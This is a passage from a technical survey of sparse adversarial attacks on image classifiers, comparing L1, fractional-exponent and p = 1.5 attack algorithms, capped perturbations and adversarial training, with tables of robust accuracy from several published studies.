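The image box also makes the steepest step less sparse. The attacker pushes the value with the steepest gradient to its limit, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 covers roughly 24 values (the exact expected number is 24.7). This partly justifies SLIDE's steps, but the best number of values to change differs from image to image.

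The best percentage of values for SLIDE to move per step also differs between models. Croce and Hein tried five settings on 12 CIFAR-10 models, and the default of 1% worked best on eight of them. On one model with L2 training, robust accuracy under SLIDE was 49.6% with the setting at 0.1%, 35.1% at 1% and 67.4% at 10%, so choosing 10% instead of 1% could have nearly doubled the model's apparent robustness.

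Their own attack, L1-APGD, adjusts how many values each step moves as it runs. It begins by moving 20% of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular checkpoints, it counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed and divides by 1.5. If that perturbation changes 300 values, the next steps move 200 each. The steps become sparser as the perturbation does. By the end, each step typically moves about twice as many values as the budget could fully change, which is close to what the theory predicts.

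The step size starts at the full budget. At each checkpoint, it shrinks by a third if the perturbation has stopped becoming much sparser. Otherwise it returns to its starting value, and the search resumes from the best perturbation found. The stronger version of the attack runs 30% of its steps at three times the real budget, 30% at twice the budget, and the rest at the real budget. The larger budgets help because the best perturbations tend to lie on the edges of the permitted set, which are easier to approach from outside.

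### How L1-APGD compares with earlier attacks

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 images. The L1 budget is 12 on CIFAR-10, enough to turn four black pixels white, and 60 on ImageNet. Each single attack ran for 100 steps, except EAD, which ran for 900. L1-AutoAttack is an ensemble with a larger computing budget that combines repeated runs of L1-APGD with another gradient attack and Square Attack, a black-box search that changes square regions.

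| Model | EAD | SLIDE | Brendel-Bethge | L1-APGD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 training | 64.6 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-10, training on L1, L2 and L-infinity | 51.6 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 40.3 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 30.2 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | 14.5 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, L2 training | 45.6 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 43.6 | 40.5 |
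| ImageNet, L-infinity training | 11.7 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

L1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on 11 of the 12 CIFAR-10 models, though by only about a percentage point on some. It took 254 seconds to run 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, compared with 3,612 seconds for the Brendel-Bethge attack. With ten restarts, however, Brendel-Bethge slightly outperformed the ensemble on the L1-trained model, reducing its accuracy to 59.9%. Croce and Hein had trained that model on perturbations from L1-APGD and suspect that it overfitted to them slightly.

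The twelfth CIFAR-10 model suffers from gradient masking. Its accuracy was 79.4% on unaltered images, 72.6% under Brendel-Bethge and 41.4% under L1-APGD, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.2%.

Published L1 robust accuracies were often too high as well. The model trained on all three distances had a reported accuracy of 53.0%, which the ensemble lowered to 46.5%. Another model's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 7.6%.

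Croce and Hein's attack needs a fixed budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes an L1 version of FMN, a minimum-distance attack that raises its budget while the model is still right and lowers it once the model errs. Until the first error, FMN estimates the budget it needs by dividing the correct label's remaining lead by the largest absolute gradient entry, then adding the result to the change made so far. If the lead is 2 points and that entry is 0.5 points per unit of change, the estimate is the change so far plus 4 units.

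FMN's gradient steps change every value, so the sparsity of its perturbations comes only from the L1 projection. The published version applies this projection before clipping.

### Do L1 attacks need large changes?

L1 attacks find sparse perturbations, but they might succeed just as often with a more even spread. Shirian and colleagues tested this in 2026 with their cap on the change to each colour value, written c:

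$$\sum_i|\delta_i|\le B,\qquad |\delta_i|\le c,\qquad 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1 .$$

When c = 1, this is the ordinary L1 attack problem. Using the full L1 budget of 4 requires changing at least 64 values when the cap c is 16/255, and at least 510 when it is 2/255. To apply the cap, Shirian and colleagues replaced each attack's projection with the exact projection and limited the room rᵢ to c.

They also needed to measure how widely a perturbation is spread. Counting nonzero entries would give a tiny change the same weight as a large one, so they used the effective support:

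$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i|\delta_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

If n values all change by the same amount, the effective support is n. For the perturbation (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.4) it is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, which is less than 3 because the −0.2 change is smaller in size than the other two. Applying the formula to the average distances in the EAD table gives an effective support on CIFAR-10 of roughly 1,200 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 100 for EAD.

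The main experiment ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN on six standard models, for a total of 18 settings. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar test set with 100 classes) and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. That cap was never above 32/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, the largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective support rose by a median of 177%.

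The 97% is partly built in, since the caps were chosen to keep at least 95%. How small the caps could be is more informative. The median was 8/255, the size of a common L-infinity budget. Some examples:

| Model and attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 146% |
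| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, SLIDE | 32/255 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 48% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, L1-APGD | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% | 1,032% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, FMN | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% | 240% |
| ImageNet, ViT, L1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 649% |

Shirian and colleagues tested whether capped attacks look more spread out only because they use less of their budget. For each successful capped perturbation, they reran the uncapped attack on the same image, with that perturbation's L1 distance as the budget. For L1-APGD on CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.06 with the cap and 0.31 without it, and the effective support fell from 90 to 37 without the cap. On ImageNet, the effective support fell from 1,770 to 215. The uncapped attack succeeded on 99% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97% of the ImageNet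 ones, so for most of the images, a concentrated perturbation and a spread-out one of the same total size both worked.

Another control shows that the attack has to apply the cap while it searches. Shirian and colleagues ran uncapped attacks on a CIFAR-10 model and clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255. L1-APGD's success rate was 46.7% after clipping, compared with 92.2% when the cap applied throughout, and FMN's was 3.8%, compared with 91.9%. Clipping removes part of the total change without moving it elsewhere. FMN probably suffers more because it searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so even a small reduction can make the attack fail. A particular sparse perturbation can therefore depend heavily on its large changes even when the attacker could have found a different one that works without them.

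### How far the capped results can be trusted

The uncapped attacks were sometimes weaker than they could have been. On the ViT model, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful perturbations. At the chosen cap of 4/255, the attack's success rate was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate found at any cap. Comparing it only with the uncapped rate therefore understates how much the cap weakens the attack.

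More computation reduced this problem in the cases tested. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a cap of 64/255 gave L1-APGD a 4-point advantage after one run and a 2-point advantage after five. On CIFAR-10, stronger versions of L1-APGD and FMN still kept about 96% of their success at the caps chosen earlier.

The SLIDE results have a further weakness because the comparison changes two things at once. SLIDE used its original projection without a cap but the exact projection with one. Croce and Hein found that the exact projection tends to make SLIDE stronger, and Shirian and colleagues say this could hide some of the harm done by the cap. The same caution probably applies to FMN, since the version Pintor and colleagues published also clips after projecting. L1-APGD already uses the exact projection, so its six settings give the cleanest evidence of the cap's effect.

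The median cap also depends on the 95% threshold, rising from 8/255 to 32/255 if attacks must keep 99% of their success. The last few percent of successes therefore seem to need larger changes, or are at least harder to find without them.

The budgets were generous for standard models, since most uncapped attacks succeeded on around 90% of images or more. When the budget was halved, the median cap needed to keep 95% of the success rose from 8/255 to 16/255, and the cap needed did not fall in any setting. Large changes seem to matter more when the budget is smaller.

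### Models trained to resist attacks

The results are mixed for adversarially trained models. Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD and SLIDE on four such models at the same budgets as before. The table shows the tightest cap at which each attack kept 95% of its success.

| Model | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 training | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, training on L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
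| CIFAR-10, L-infinity training | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity training | no cap | 4/255 |

The median cap is 64/255, eight times the figure for standard models. L1-APGD could not keep 95% of its success under any cap on the two models with L-infinity training. This makes sense because such models are trained to withstand small changes to every value, and a tight cap allows only small changes. But SLIDE kept 95% of its success with a cap of 4/255 on one of the two, the ImageNet model, so the cap needed depends on the attack as well as the model. The attacks also rarely succeeded on some of the models. L1-APGD without a cap fooled the L1-trained model on only 8.7% of images, so the percentages kept are based on far fewer successes.

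### What this means for stricter budgets

When an L1 attack fools a standard model with a few large changes, this is weak evidence that the model is particularly vulnerable to sparse changes. In the capped experiments, small changes with the same total usually fool the model too.

It is also weak evidence about what an attacker could do within a stricter budget. For any perturbation, Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of powers, gives

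$$\sum_i|\delta_i|^{1/2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\|\delta\|_1\cdot S_{\text{eff}}}\; .$$

In the matched CIFAR-10 test, the median effective support was 37 for uncapped L1-APGD and 90 for the capped version. A perturbation that uses the full L1 budget of 4 has a sum at p = 1/2 of at least 12 if its effective support is 37, and at least 19 if it is 90. Even the smaller sum is at least three times what a budget of 4 at that exponent allows, so an attacker with that stricter budget would have to find a different perturbation.

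A stricter budget may make little practical difference for standard models, since dedicated L0 attacks can fool nearly all of them with ten or twenty pixels. It is more likely to change the result for adversarially trained models, where both the total change and its distribution affect whether an attack succeeds. The L1 experiments can't show by how much, because none of them limits the attacker using a norm with an exponent below one.

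## Experiments that vary the exponent, below and above one

An attack experiment can use an exponent below one in two ways. The exponent can define the budget, so that the attacker may use any perturbation whose p-th-power sum stays under a limit. It can also define a penalty that favours sparse perturbations during the search, in which case the researchers judge the results by something else, such as the number of changed pixels. Most attack work with p below one uses it in the search. If a p = 1/2 penalty helps an attacker find a three-pixel perturbation, that is evidence about L0 budgets, whichever search method found it, but measuring robustness to a fractional threat model requires a fractional budget.

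### Three threshold rules

Attacks with a penalty alternate between two operations. A gradient step moves each entry of the perturbation to a new value v, which brings the model closer to an error. The attack then replaces v with the value u that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,(u-v)^2+\lambda\,|u|^p .$$

The first term keeps u near v, the second penalizes the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between them. The p-th-power sum has a separate term for each coordinate, so the attack can solve this problem one coordinate at a time. For a few exponents, the solution has an exact formula.

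Under L1, the solution is the soft threshold, the shrinking step that EAD uses. It reduces the size of v by λ, stopping at zero. Under L0, the penalty is λ for any nonzero value. Keeping v therefore adds λ to the objective, and setting it to zero adds v²/2, so the hard threshold keeps v unchanged if its size exceeds √(2λ) and sets it to zero otherwise.

For p = 1/2, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023), in *GSE*, use a formula from earlier work on image deblurring:

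$$u=\tfrac23\,v\left(1+\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi}{3}-\tfrac{2\varphi}{3}\Big)\right),\qquad \varphi=\arccos\!\Big(\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\big(\tfrac{|v|}{3}\big)^{-3/2}\Big).$$

The result u is nonzero only when |v| exceeds 1.5 λ^(2/3). Just above this threshold, u is two-thirds of v, so it jumps from zero instead of growing continuously as it does under L1.

With λ = 1/8, the thresholds are 0.125 for L1, 0.375 for p = 1/2 and 0.5 for L0. Suppose the gradient step gives v = 0.6. The L1 rule subtracts 0.125 and returns 0.475. The L0 rule compares a cost of 0.125 for keeping the value with 0.18 for erasing it, and keeps 0.6. The p = 1/2 rule returns 0.513. Other values of v give:

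| v | L1 | p = 1/2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.343 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.513 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.935 | 1 |

At this λ, the p = 1/2 rule erases more small changes than L1 does and takes less off the large ones.

These rules get around the infinite slope of the p-th-power sum at zero, because they compare zero directly with the best nonzero value. But an unchanged pixel still has to clear the threshold in a single step. Let t be the step size and g the gradient at that pixel. The step moves the pixel by t|g|, and the penalty for that step is tλ, so the pixel stays changed only if

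$$|g|>\lambda\ \ (\text{L1}),\qquad |g|>1.5\,\lambda^{2/3}\,t^{-1/3}\ \ (p=\tfrac12),\qquad |g|>\sqrt{2\lambda/t}\ \ (\text{L0}).$$

Under L1, the gradient needed does not depend on the step size. Cutting the step size to one-eighth doubles the gradient needed at p = 1/2 and raises it 2.8-fold under L0. Small steps are therefore still a problem at p = 1/2, but a milder one than under L0.

### PDPGD: setting the penalty during the search

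The hard part of any penalty attack is choosing λ. If it is too high, the attack never fools the model, and if it is too low, the attack changes more than it needs to. EAD has to repeat its whole search, whereas PDPGD, the attack by Matyasko and Chau, adjusts the balance as it goes. It minimises

$$w_1\,D(\delta)+w_2\,\log\!\big(1+e^{m}\big),$$

where D is the chosen distance and m is the correct label's lead over its closest rival. The weights w₁ and w₂ always add up to 1. While the model still gives the correct label, the attack shifts weight to the second term, and once the model errs it can shift weight back to the distance. The λ in the threshold rule is w₁/w₂, so it falls for as long as the model resists, and more pixels survive each step.

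For colour images, the attack applies the rule to the channel with the largest change in each pixel. If the rule reduces that change to zero, the attack resets the whole pixel. The penalty therefore applies to pixels rather than channel values, and small changes become exactly zero, even at p = 1/2.

Matyasko and Chau derived the hard threshold for L0. They also examined p = 1/2, p = 2/3 and L1 as substitutes, since all three have exact formulas. Their L0 attack did well, and the table gives the average number of pixels it needed to change on CIFAR-10. "Starts" are runs from different random perturbations.

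| Model | PDPGD, 10 starts | PDPGD, 100 starts | CornerSearch | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.16 | 2.86 | 3.98 | 6.80 |
| L-infinity training | 4.38 | 3.99 | 5.76 | 9.60 |
| L2 training | 5.07 | 4.60 | 6.50 | 9.78 |

With 10 starts, PDPGD took about 22 minutes for 1,000 images, the same as the Brendel-Bethge attack, while CornerSearch took over six and a half hours. CornerSearch was still better at the smallest budget of one pixel, where it reduced the standard model's accuracy to 56.5%, compared with 67.2% for PDPGD with 100 starts. With five pixels, PDPGD was better, reducing accuracy to 7.1%, compared with 27.7% for CornerSearch. This makes sense because CornerSearch tries changes at every pixel, which works well for finding a single good one.

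Random starts may also explain PDPGD's large advantage in one L1 test. On an MNIST model trained against L-infinity attacks, PDPGD's average L1 distance was 2.32, compared with 6.73 for EAD. PDPGD starts from random changes of up to 0.5, which move some pixels past the brightness threshold that Tramèr and Boneh found in a similar model.

The supplementary tables break the L0 results down by model, pixel budget and number of starts, but not by the exponent p. They list only one L0 attack, and the settings Matyasko and Chau report for it don't include an exponent. A reader therefore can't tell which of p = 1/2, p = 2/3, L1 and the hard threshold produced the published numbers, or whether p = 1/2 did better than the others.

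### GSE: growing groups of pixels

GSE (group-wise sparse and explainable) looks for small changes in a few connected regions, preferably on the main object in the picture. Sadiku and colleagues say that a p = 1/2 penalty alone gives very sparse perturbations, but the changes are large and easy to see, and they may not fall on the most important pixels. They therefore use the penalty only to choose where to make changes, and set the size of the changes in a second phase.

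The first phase takes up 30 of the 200 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Every pixel has its own λ, which the attack updates after each iteration:

1. Mark the pixels that the perturbation changes.
2. Blur the marks, so that pixels close to a change get a value between 0 and 1.
3. Divide λ by 1 plus that value for those pixels. For all the others, divide λ by a constant q below 1, which raises it.

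The threshold grows as λ^(2/3), so halving λ lowers it by 37%. On CIFAR-10, where q is 0.25, λ quadruples in one iteration at every pixel far from a change, which raises the threshold there 2.5-fold. The changes therefore spread outwards from the first few pixels, and the threshold in the rest of the image soon becomes too high for pixels there to change.

The second phase works only on the pixels whose λ ended up below its starting value. It drops the p = 1/2 penalty and minimises the loss plus a multiple of the L2 distance, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

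Sadiku and colleagues measure how well the changes cluster by counting the square patches of a fixed size, including overlapping ones, that contain at least one changed pixel. With 3 × 3 patches, a single changed pixel away from the edge falls in 9 patches. Two changed pixels fall in a total of 18 patches if they are far apart, but only 12 if they are side by side. The count therefore tends to be lower when fewer pixels change and when the changed pixels are close together.

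For targeted attacks, the reported reduction in the number of patches, averaged over target labels, is 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet. The full numbers are below, with those for the two competing attacks that produce grouped changes. GSE and StrAttack succeeded every time in these tests.

| Model | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl | FWnucl's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 262 | 534 | 564 | 85.8% |
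| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16,724 | 20,921 | 26,591 | 7.3% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 4,571 | 13,349 | 7,427 | 11.2% |

The 50.9% figure is relative to StrAttack, and the 38.4% figure is relative to FWnucl on the ViT model. FWnucl succeeded in about one attempt in nine on that model, and its average covers only those successes. GSE's reduction relative to StrAttack on the same model is 66%, so the headline 38.4% probably understates GSE's advantage there. On ResNet-50 the reduction is only 20%.

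These perturbations are not sparse by the standards of L0 attacks. In untargeted attacks, GSE changed an average of 42 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,629 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, while PDPGD needed about three pixels on its own standard CIFAR-10 model. GSE changes more pixels because it keeps each change small and the changed pixels connected. Against a ResNet-50 with L2 training, it changed 14,246 pixels, about 16% of the image.

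The only ablation, on ResNet-50, varies the length of the first phase, so it does not isolate how much of the gain comes from the quasi-norm. As that phase grew from 10 to 100 iterations, the number of separate clusters fell from 16.3 to 4.4 and the number of touched patches from 3,529 to 2,656. The success rate stayed at 100% and the L2 distance hardly changed. But a longer first phase means more iterations of both the p = 1/2 rule and the discount for neighbouring pixels. The discount rewards adjacency directly, so it is the more likely cause. A direct test would replace the p = 1/2 rule with the soft or hard threshold and change nothing else, but Sadiku and colleagues report no such run.

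### Searching inside a fractional budget

The method by Wang and colleagues differs in treating the p-th-power sum as a hard limit, which makes it a natural starting point for a true fractional attack. It switches between two kinds of step, depending on whether the current point has reached the limit.

If some budget is left, the method takes a Frank-Wolfe step. It replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best permitted point for that approximation, and moves part of the way there. That point puts the entire budget on the coordinate with the steepest gradient, but the straight line to it can leave the permitted set because the set is not convex. Take a budget of 1 at p = 1/2 and a current perturbation of (0.5, 0). If the second coordinate now has the steepest gradient, the target is (0, 1). The search has to stop one-ninth of the way there, at (4/9, 1/9), because the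 square roots of the coordinates, 2/3 and 1/3, already add up to 1.

Once the budget is used up, the method takes a gradient step and projects the result onto a weighted L1 set, in which the weight of each coordinate is the slope of the p-th-power sum at its current value. At (4/9, 1/9) the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, and the limit becomes

$$0.75\,\delta_1+1.5\,\delta_2\le 0.5 .$$

The method also preserves every sign and keeps every zero at zero. All points that satisfy these conditions lie within the real budget. If the gradient favours the second coordinate strongly enough, the projection lands on (0, 1/3). This uses only 0.58 of the budget, so the next Frank-Wolfe step can move towards (0, 1) without leaving the set. The detour is necessary because no straight path from the first coordinate to the second stays inside the set.

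Wang and colleagues prove that if the objective is smooth, the points the search settles on satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum. Their bound on the number of iterations also requires a convex objective, so it does not apply to the loss of a neural network.

Their experiments used synthetic data. In one, they recovered signals with 1,000 entries, 100 of them nonzero. Recovery with a budget at p = 1/2 needed about 550 measurements to succeed every time, fewer than the L0 and L1 methods they compared it with. With 1,000 measurements, L1 also always succeeded, but its solutions contained a median of about 110 tiny entries that should have been zero, while the p = 1/2 solutions had almost none. This matters when using a fractional search to find L0 attacks, because L0 counts every changed pixel, however small the change.

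Speed depended heavily on the exponent. At p = 0.4, the new method took 22 seconds to project a list of 100,000 numbers, about two-thirds as many as in a resized ImageNet photograph, while an earlier method took 750 seconds. At p = 0.8, the new method took 133 seconds and the earlier one took 15.

Wang and colleagues did not test the method on a classifier. Sadiku and colleagues cite it as a way to generate sparse attacks, but their own attack, GSE, uses a penalty and a different algorithm, and they do not compare GSE with it. An attacker would also have to add the constraint that pixel values stay within their valid range, which usually rules out the one-coordinate Frank-Wolfe step.

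### An exponent of 1.5 for visible changes

For exponents above one, the permitted set is convex and the Frank-Wolfe step can take the image box into account. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show people which features a classifier associates with a label. The method changes a picture until the classifier confidently gives it another label. Turning a cougar into a cheetah, for instance, should add spots. The problem has the same form as a targeted attack, but the changes have to be visible and meaningful. This works only on models trained to resist attacks, since a standard model's label changes without any recognisable change to the picture.

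Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5 as a compromise between L1 and L2. Under an L2 budget, the changes spread into the background, while under L1 they fell on too few pixels, some of which took on unnatural, extreme colours.

Existing methods could not project onto a p = 1.5 budget efficiently, so they developed Auto-Frank-Wolfe. Write g for the gradient of the quantity to increase, and rᵢ for the room that value i has in the direction of its gradient. The best point for the linear approximation is

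$$|\delta_i|=\min\!\left(\Big(\frac{|g_i|}{p\,\mu}\Big)^{1/(p-1)},\;r_i\right),$$

with μ chosen so that the perturbation uses the whole budget, or with every value at its limit if the budget allows that. At p = 2 the exponent 1/(p − 1) is 1, so the changes are proportional to the gradient until they reach the edge of the box. At p = 1.5 it is 2, and they are proportional to the gradient's square. For the gradient (3, −2, 1, 0.5), the sizes are in the ratio 6 : 4 : 2 : 1 at p = 2 and 36 : 16 : 4 : 1 at p = 1.5. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100, and the second value receives about 10⁻¹⁸ times as much as the first. Lowering p towards one therefore concentrates each step on the steepest coordinates.

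The search then moves a fraction of the way to this point. The fraction shrinks over the run and depends on the number of iterations available. Because the budget is convex, the result stays within it.

In a user study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged whether altered versions of 94 ImageNet images had each of three qualities. The table shows how often they said yes.

| Quality | L1 | p = 1.5 | L2 |
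|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the new label | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The advantage of p = 1.5 over L2 is statistically significant for realism (p-value 0.02) and subtlety (p-value 0.00005). These tests appear to treat every answer as independent, but answers from the same person usually aren't, so the evidence for realism is weaker than it looks.

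Boreiko and colleagues also computed a standard image quality score, where lower is better. On a model fine-tuned to resist several distances, the average was 14.8 for p = 1.5, 15.5 for L2 and 22.6 for L1. Before fine-tuning, when the same model had only L2 training, L2 scored best at 15.6, and p = 1.5 scored 16.4. The budgets were 400 for L1, 50 for p = 1.5 and 12 for L2. Budgets for different norms can't be converted exactly, and a different choice might have changed the ranking. L1 was clearly worst in all of these comparisons, but the case for p = 1.5 over L2 is modest and depends on the model.

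### Measuring sparsity and smoothness between one and two

Boreiko and colleagues compared three exponents. Duhme and colleagues tested 22, from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 plus 1.01, on nine network designs and four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs. Budgets measured with different exponents aren't directly comparable, so for every model, test set and exponent, they sensibly chose the budget at which the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. For a model that classifies 90% of unaltered pictures correctly, this is the budget that lowers accuracy to 30%. All the perturbations they compare are therefore about equally damaging.

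They measured sparsity in two ways, both of which largely ignore tiny changes. The Hoyer measure for a perturbation with N entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt N-\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt N-1},$$

which is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. The ratio inside it is the square root of the effective support that Shirian and colleagues used for their capped L1 attacks. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally a population shares its income. Here it measures how unequally the entries share the total change. For the three four-pixel perturbations from the beginning, the two measures agree on the order:

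| Measure | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 |

Duhme and colleagues introduced three measures of the spatial smoothness of adversarial perturbations, because no established measure existed. Two smooth the perturbation at ten strengths and record how much it changes, with less weight on the stronger settings. One uses a Gaussian blur and the other filters out high frequencies. A perturbation that was already smooth changes little. The third measure is the error from predicting each pixel of the perturbation from its neighbours by linear extrapolation. Unlike any Lp distance, all three depend on where in the image the perturbation alters pixels.

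These formulas do not divide by the overall size of the perturbation, so halving every entry halves the recorded change and makes the perturbation count as smoother, even though its pattern is identical. Scaling does not affect the Hoyer and Gini measures. An attack with an L2 budget favours perturbations of small L2 size, so part of the measured rise in smoothness towards p = 2 could be due to a fall in size.

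Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 over the tested range, then chose the exponent that maximized the lowest score. The best exponents clustered tightly around 1.3 for convolutional networks. They varied more for transformers, but were mostly between 1.4 and 1.5. Smoothness stopped improving at about 1.4, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. They conclude that the best range is 1.3 to 1.5, and that the usual choices of L1 and L2 are generally suboptimal when both smoothness and sparsity matter.

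If sparsity falls steadily from p = 1 to p = 2 while smoothness rises, the rescaling gives L1 a smoothness of 0 and L2 a sparsity of 0. Both ends then lose automatically, so finding that an exponent in the middle wins tells us little. The experiment can show only where in the middle the balance lies, and even two straight lines would cross at 1.5.

For adversarially trained models, the best exponents were generally higher and more scattered. One transformer's best exponent rose from 1.3 to 1.7. Attacks with p near one also had to change almost the whole image, and Duhme and colleagues infer from this that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. This is plausible, but the budget for each model grows until accuracy falls to a third, so more resistant models receive larger perturbations.

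### The change of algorithm at p = 1

The results closest to L1 are the hardest to interpret because Duhme and colleagues used two different attacks. They ran L1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which is defined only for exponents above one, from p = 1.01 upwards. They included p = 1.01 to compare the attacks at nearly the same exponent, and went no closer to one because smaller values caused numerical problems.

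Their account of that comparison contradicts itself. They first describe the L1-APGD perturbations as noticeably less sparse than those of Auto-Frank-Wolfe at 1.01, based on the Hoyer and Gini curves, but later say the same curves show that L1-APGD is sparser. They also count changed pixels, and by that measure L1-APGD is less sparse on most models. The pixel count supports the first version, but it can't settle what the Hoyer and Gini measures show, because it counts tiny and large changes equally.

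Both sparsity measures also peak near p = 1.3, although one would expect sparsity to keep rising as p falls towards 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change of algorithm. That can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not a peak at 1.3, since Auto-Frank-Wolfe produced every result from 1.01 up. Perhaps it searches poorly when p is close to 1 and each step concentrates on very few pixels. A poor search needs a larger budget to cut accuracy to a third, and a larger budget fills more of the image. If so, the peak reflects the attack's weakness near L1, and a better attack might move the best exponent closer to 1.

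On the present evidence, the measured compromise between sparsity and spatial smoothness is at p = 1.3 to 1.5, but Duhme and colleagues tested no values below one. Lowering p below one in Auto-Frank-Wolfe would not have worked. At p = 1/2, the exponent 1/(p − 1) becomes −2, so the formula would give the largest changes to the pixels with the smallest gradients. The result also depends on the range tested, because the sparsest and smoothest results in that range define 1 on each measure. A wider range would shift the scale, so the figure of 1.3 to 1.5 holds only for a comparison from L1 to L2.

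## Experiments with trained defences and detectors

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a classifier resist attacks. At each training step, an attack perturbs a batch of pictures, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that it labels the perturbed pictures correctly. With θ for the weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\delta_i}\;L(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i),$$

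where every δᵢ must respect the budget and the image box. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is ordinary model fitting. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that the attack only approximates the inner maximum. The model therefore learns to resist the perturbations that the attack finds, which may be a small part of what the budget allows.

An attack with 20 steps needs 20 gradient calculations for every weight update, which makes training very slow. One-step attacks need much less computation, but they can cause catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define this as overfitting to a weak training attack rather than to the training images. In their example with dense perturbations, the model's accuracy suddenly rose against the one-step training attack and fell against a ten-step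 attack around the 13th pass through the data.

### Training against L1 attacks

Under L1, training can collapse even with a multi-step attack. Croce and Hein cite a CIFAR-10 model trained with an L1 version of PGD that was less than 8% robust at a budget of 12, and they saw similar failures in their own runs. They suspect that the standard attack always produces perturbations of similar sparsity. A budget of 12 allows 12 values to change by 1 or 300 values to change by 0.04, and a model that has learned to resist the first kind of change may still fail on the second.

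Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 to resist L1 perturbations, using ten steps of L1-APGD per batch. The model classified 87.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy under L1-AutoAttack was 70.6% at a budget of 8 and 60.3% at a budget of 12. Training with L1-APGD avoided the collapse that occurred with standard PGD, possibly because L1-APGD varies the sparsity of its steps, but Croce and Hein had no final explanation.

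Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, came to a similar diagnosis. Earlier attacks moved only the values with the largest gradients, which strongly favoured sparse perturbations, and models trained on them could remain vulnerable to denser ones. Their own method, Fast-EG-l1, takes a single step along the whole gradient g:

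$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\!\left(\delta+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right).$$

Here Π projects onto an L1 budget of 2ε, twice the budget used for testing. For example, with a gradient of (3, −2, 1, 0.5), ε = 1 and a perturbation that starts at zero, the step gives about (0.79, −0.53, 0.26, 0.13). Its L1 norm is 1.72, which is within the doubled budget of 2, so the projection changes nothing. Projecting onto a training budget of 1 would reduce the perturbation to (0.60, −0.33, 0.07, 0).

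The larger training budget greatly affects accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues trained and tested at a budget of 12, accuracy was 69.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 38.2% under attack. Doubling the training budget raised these to 76.1% and 50.3%, while tripling it gave 70.1% and 48.1%. The table compares Fast-EG-l1 with other training methods at the same test budget. All except L1-APGD need little compute, and most of these were designed for other norms.

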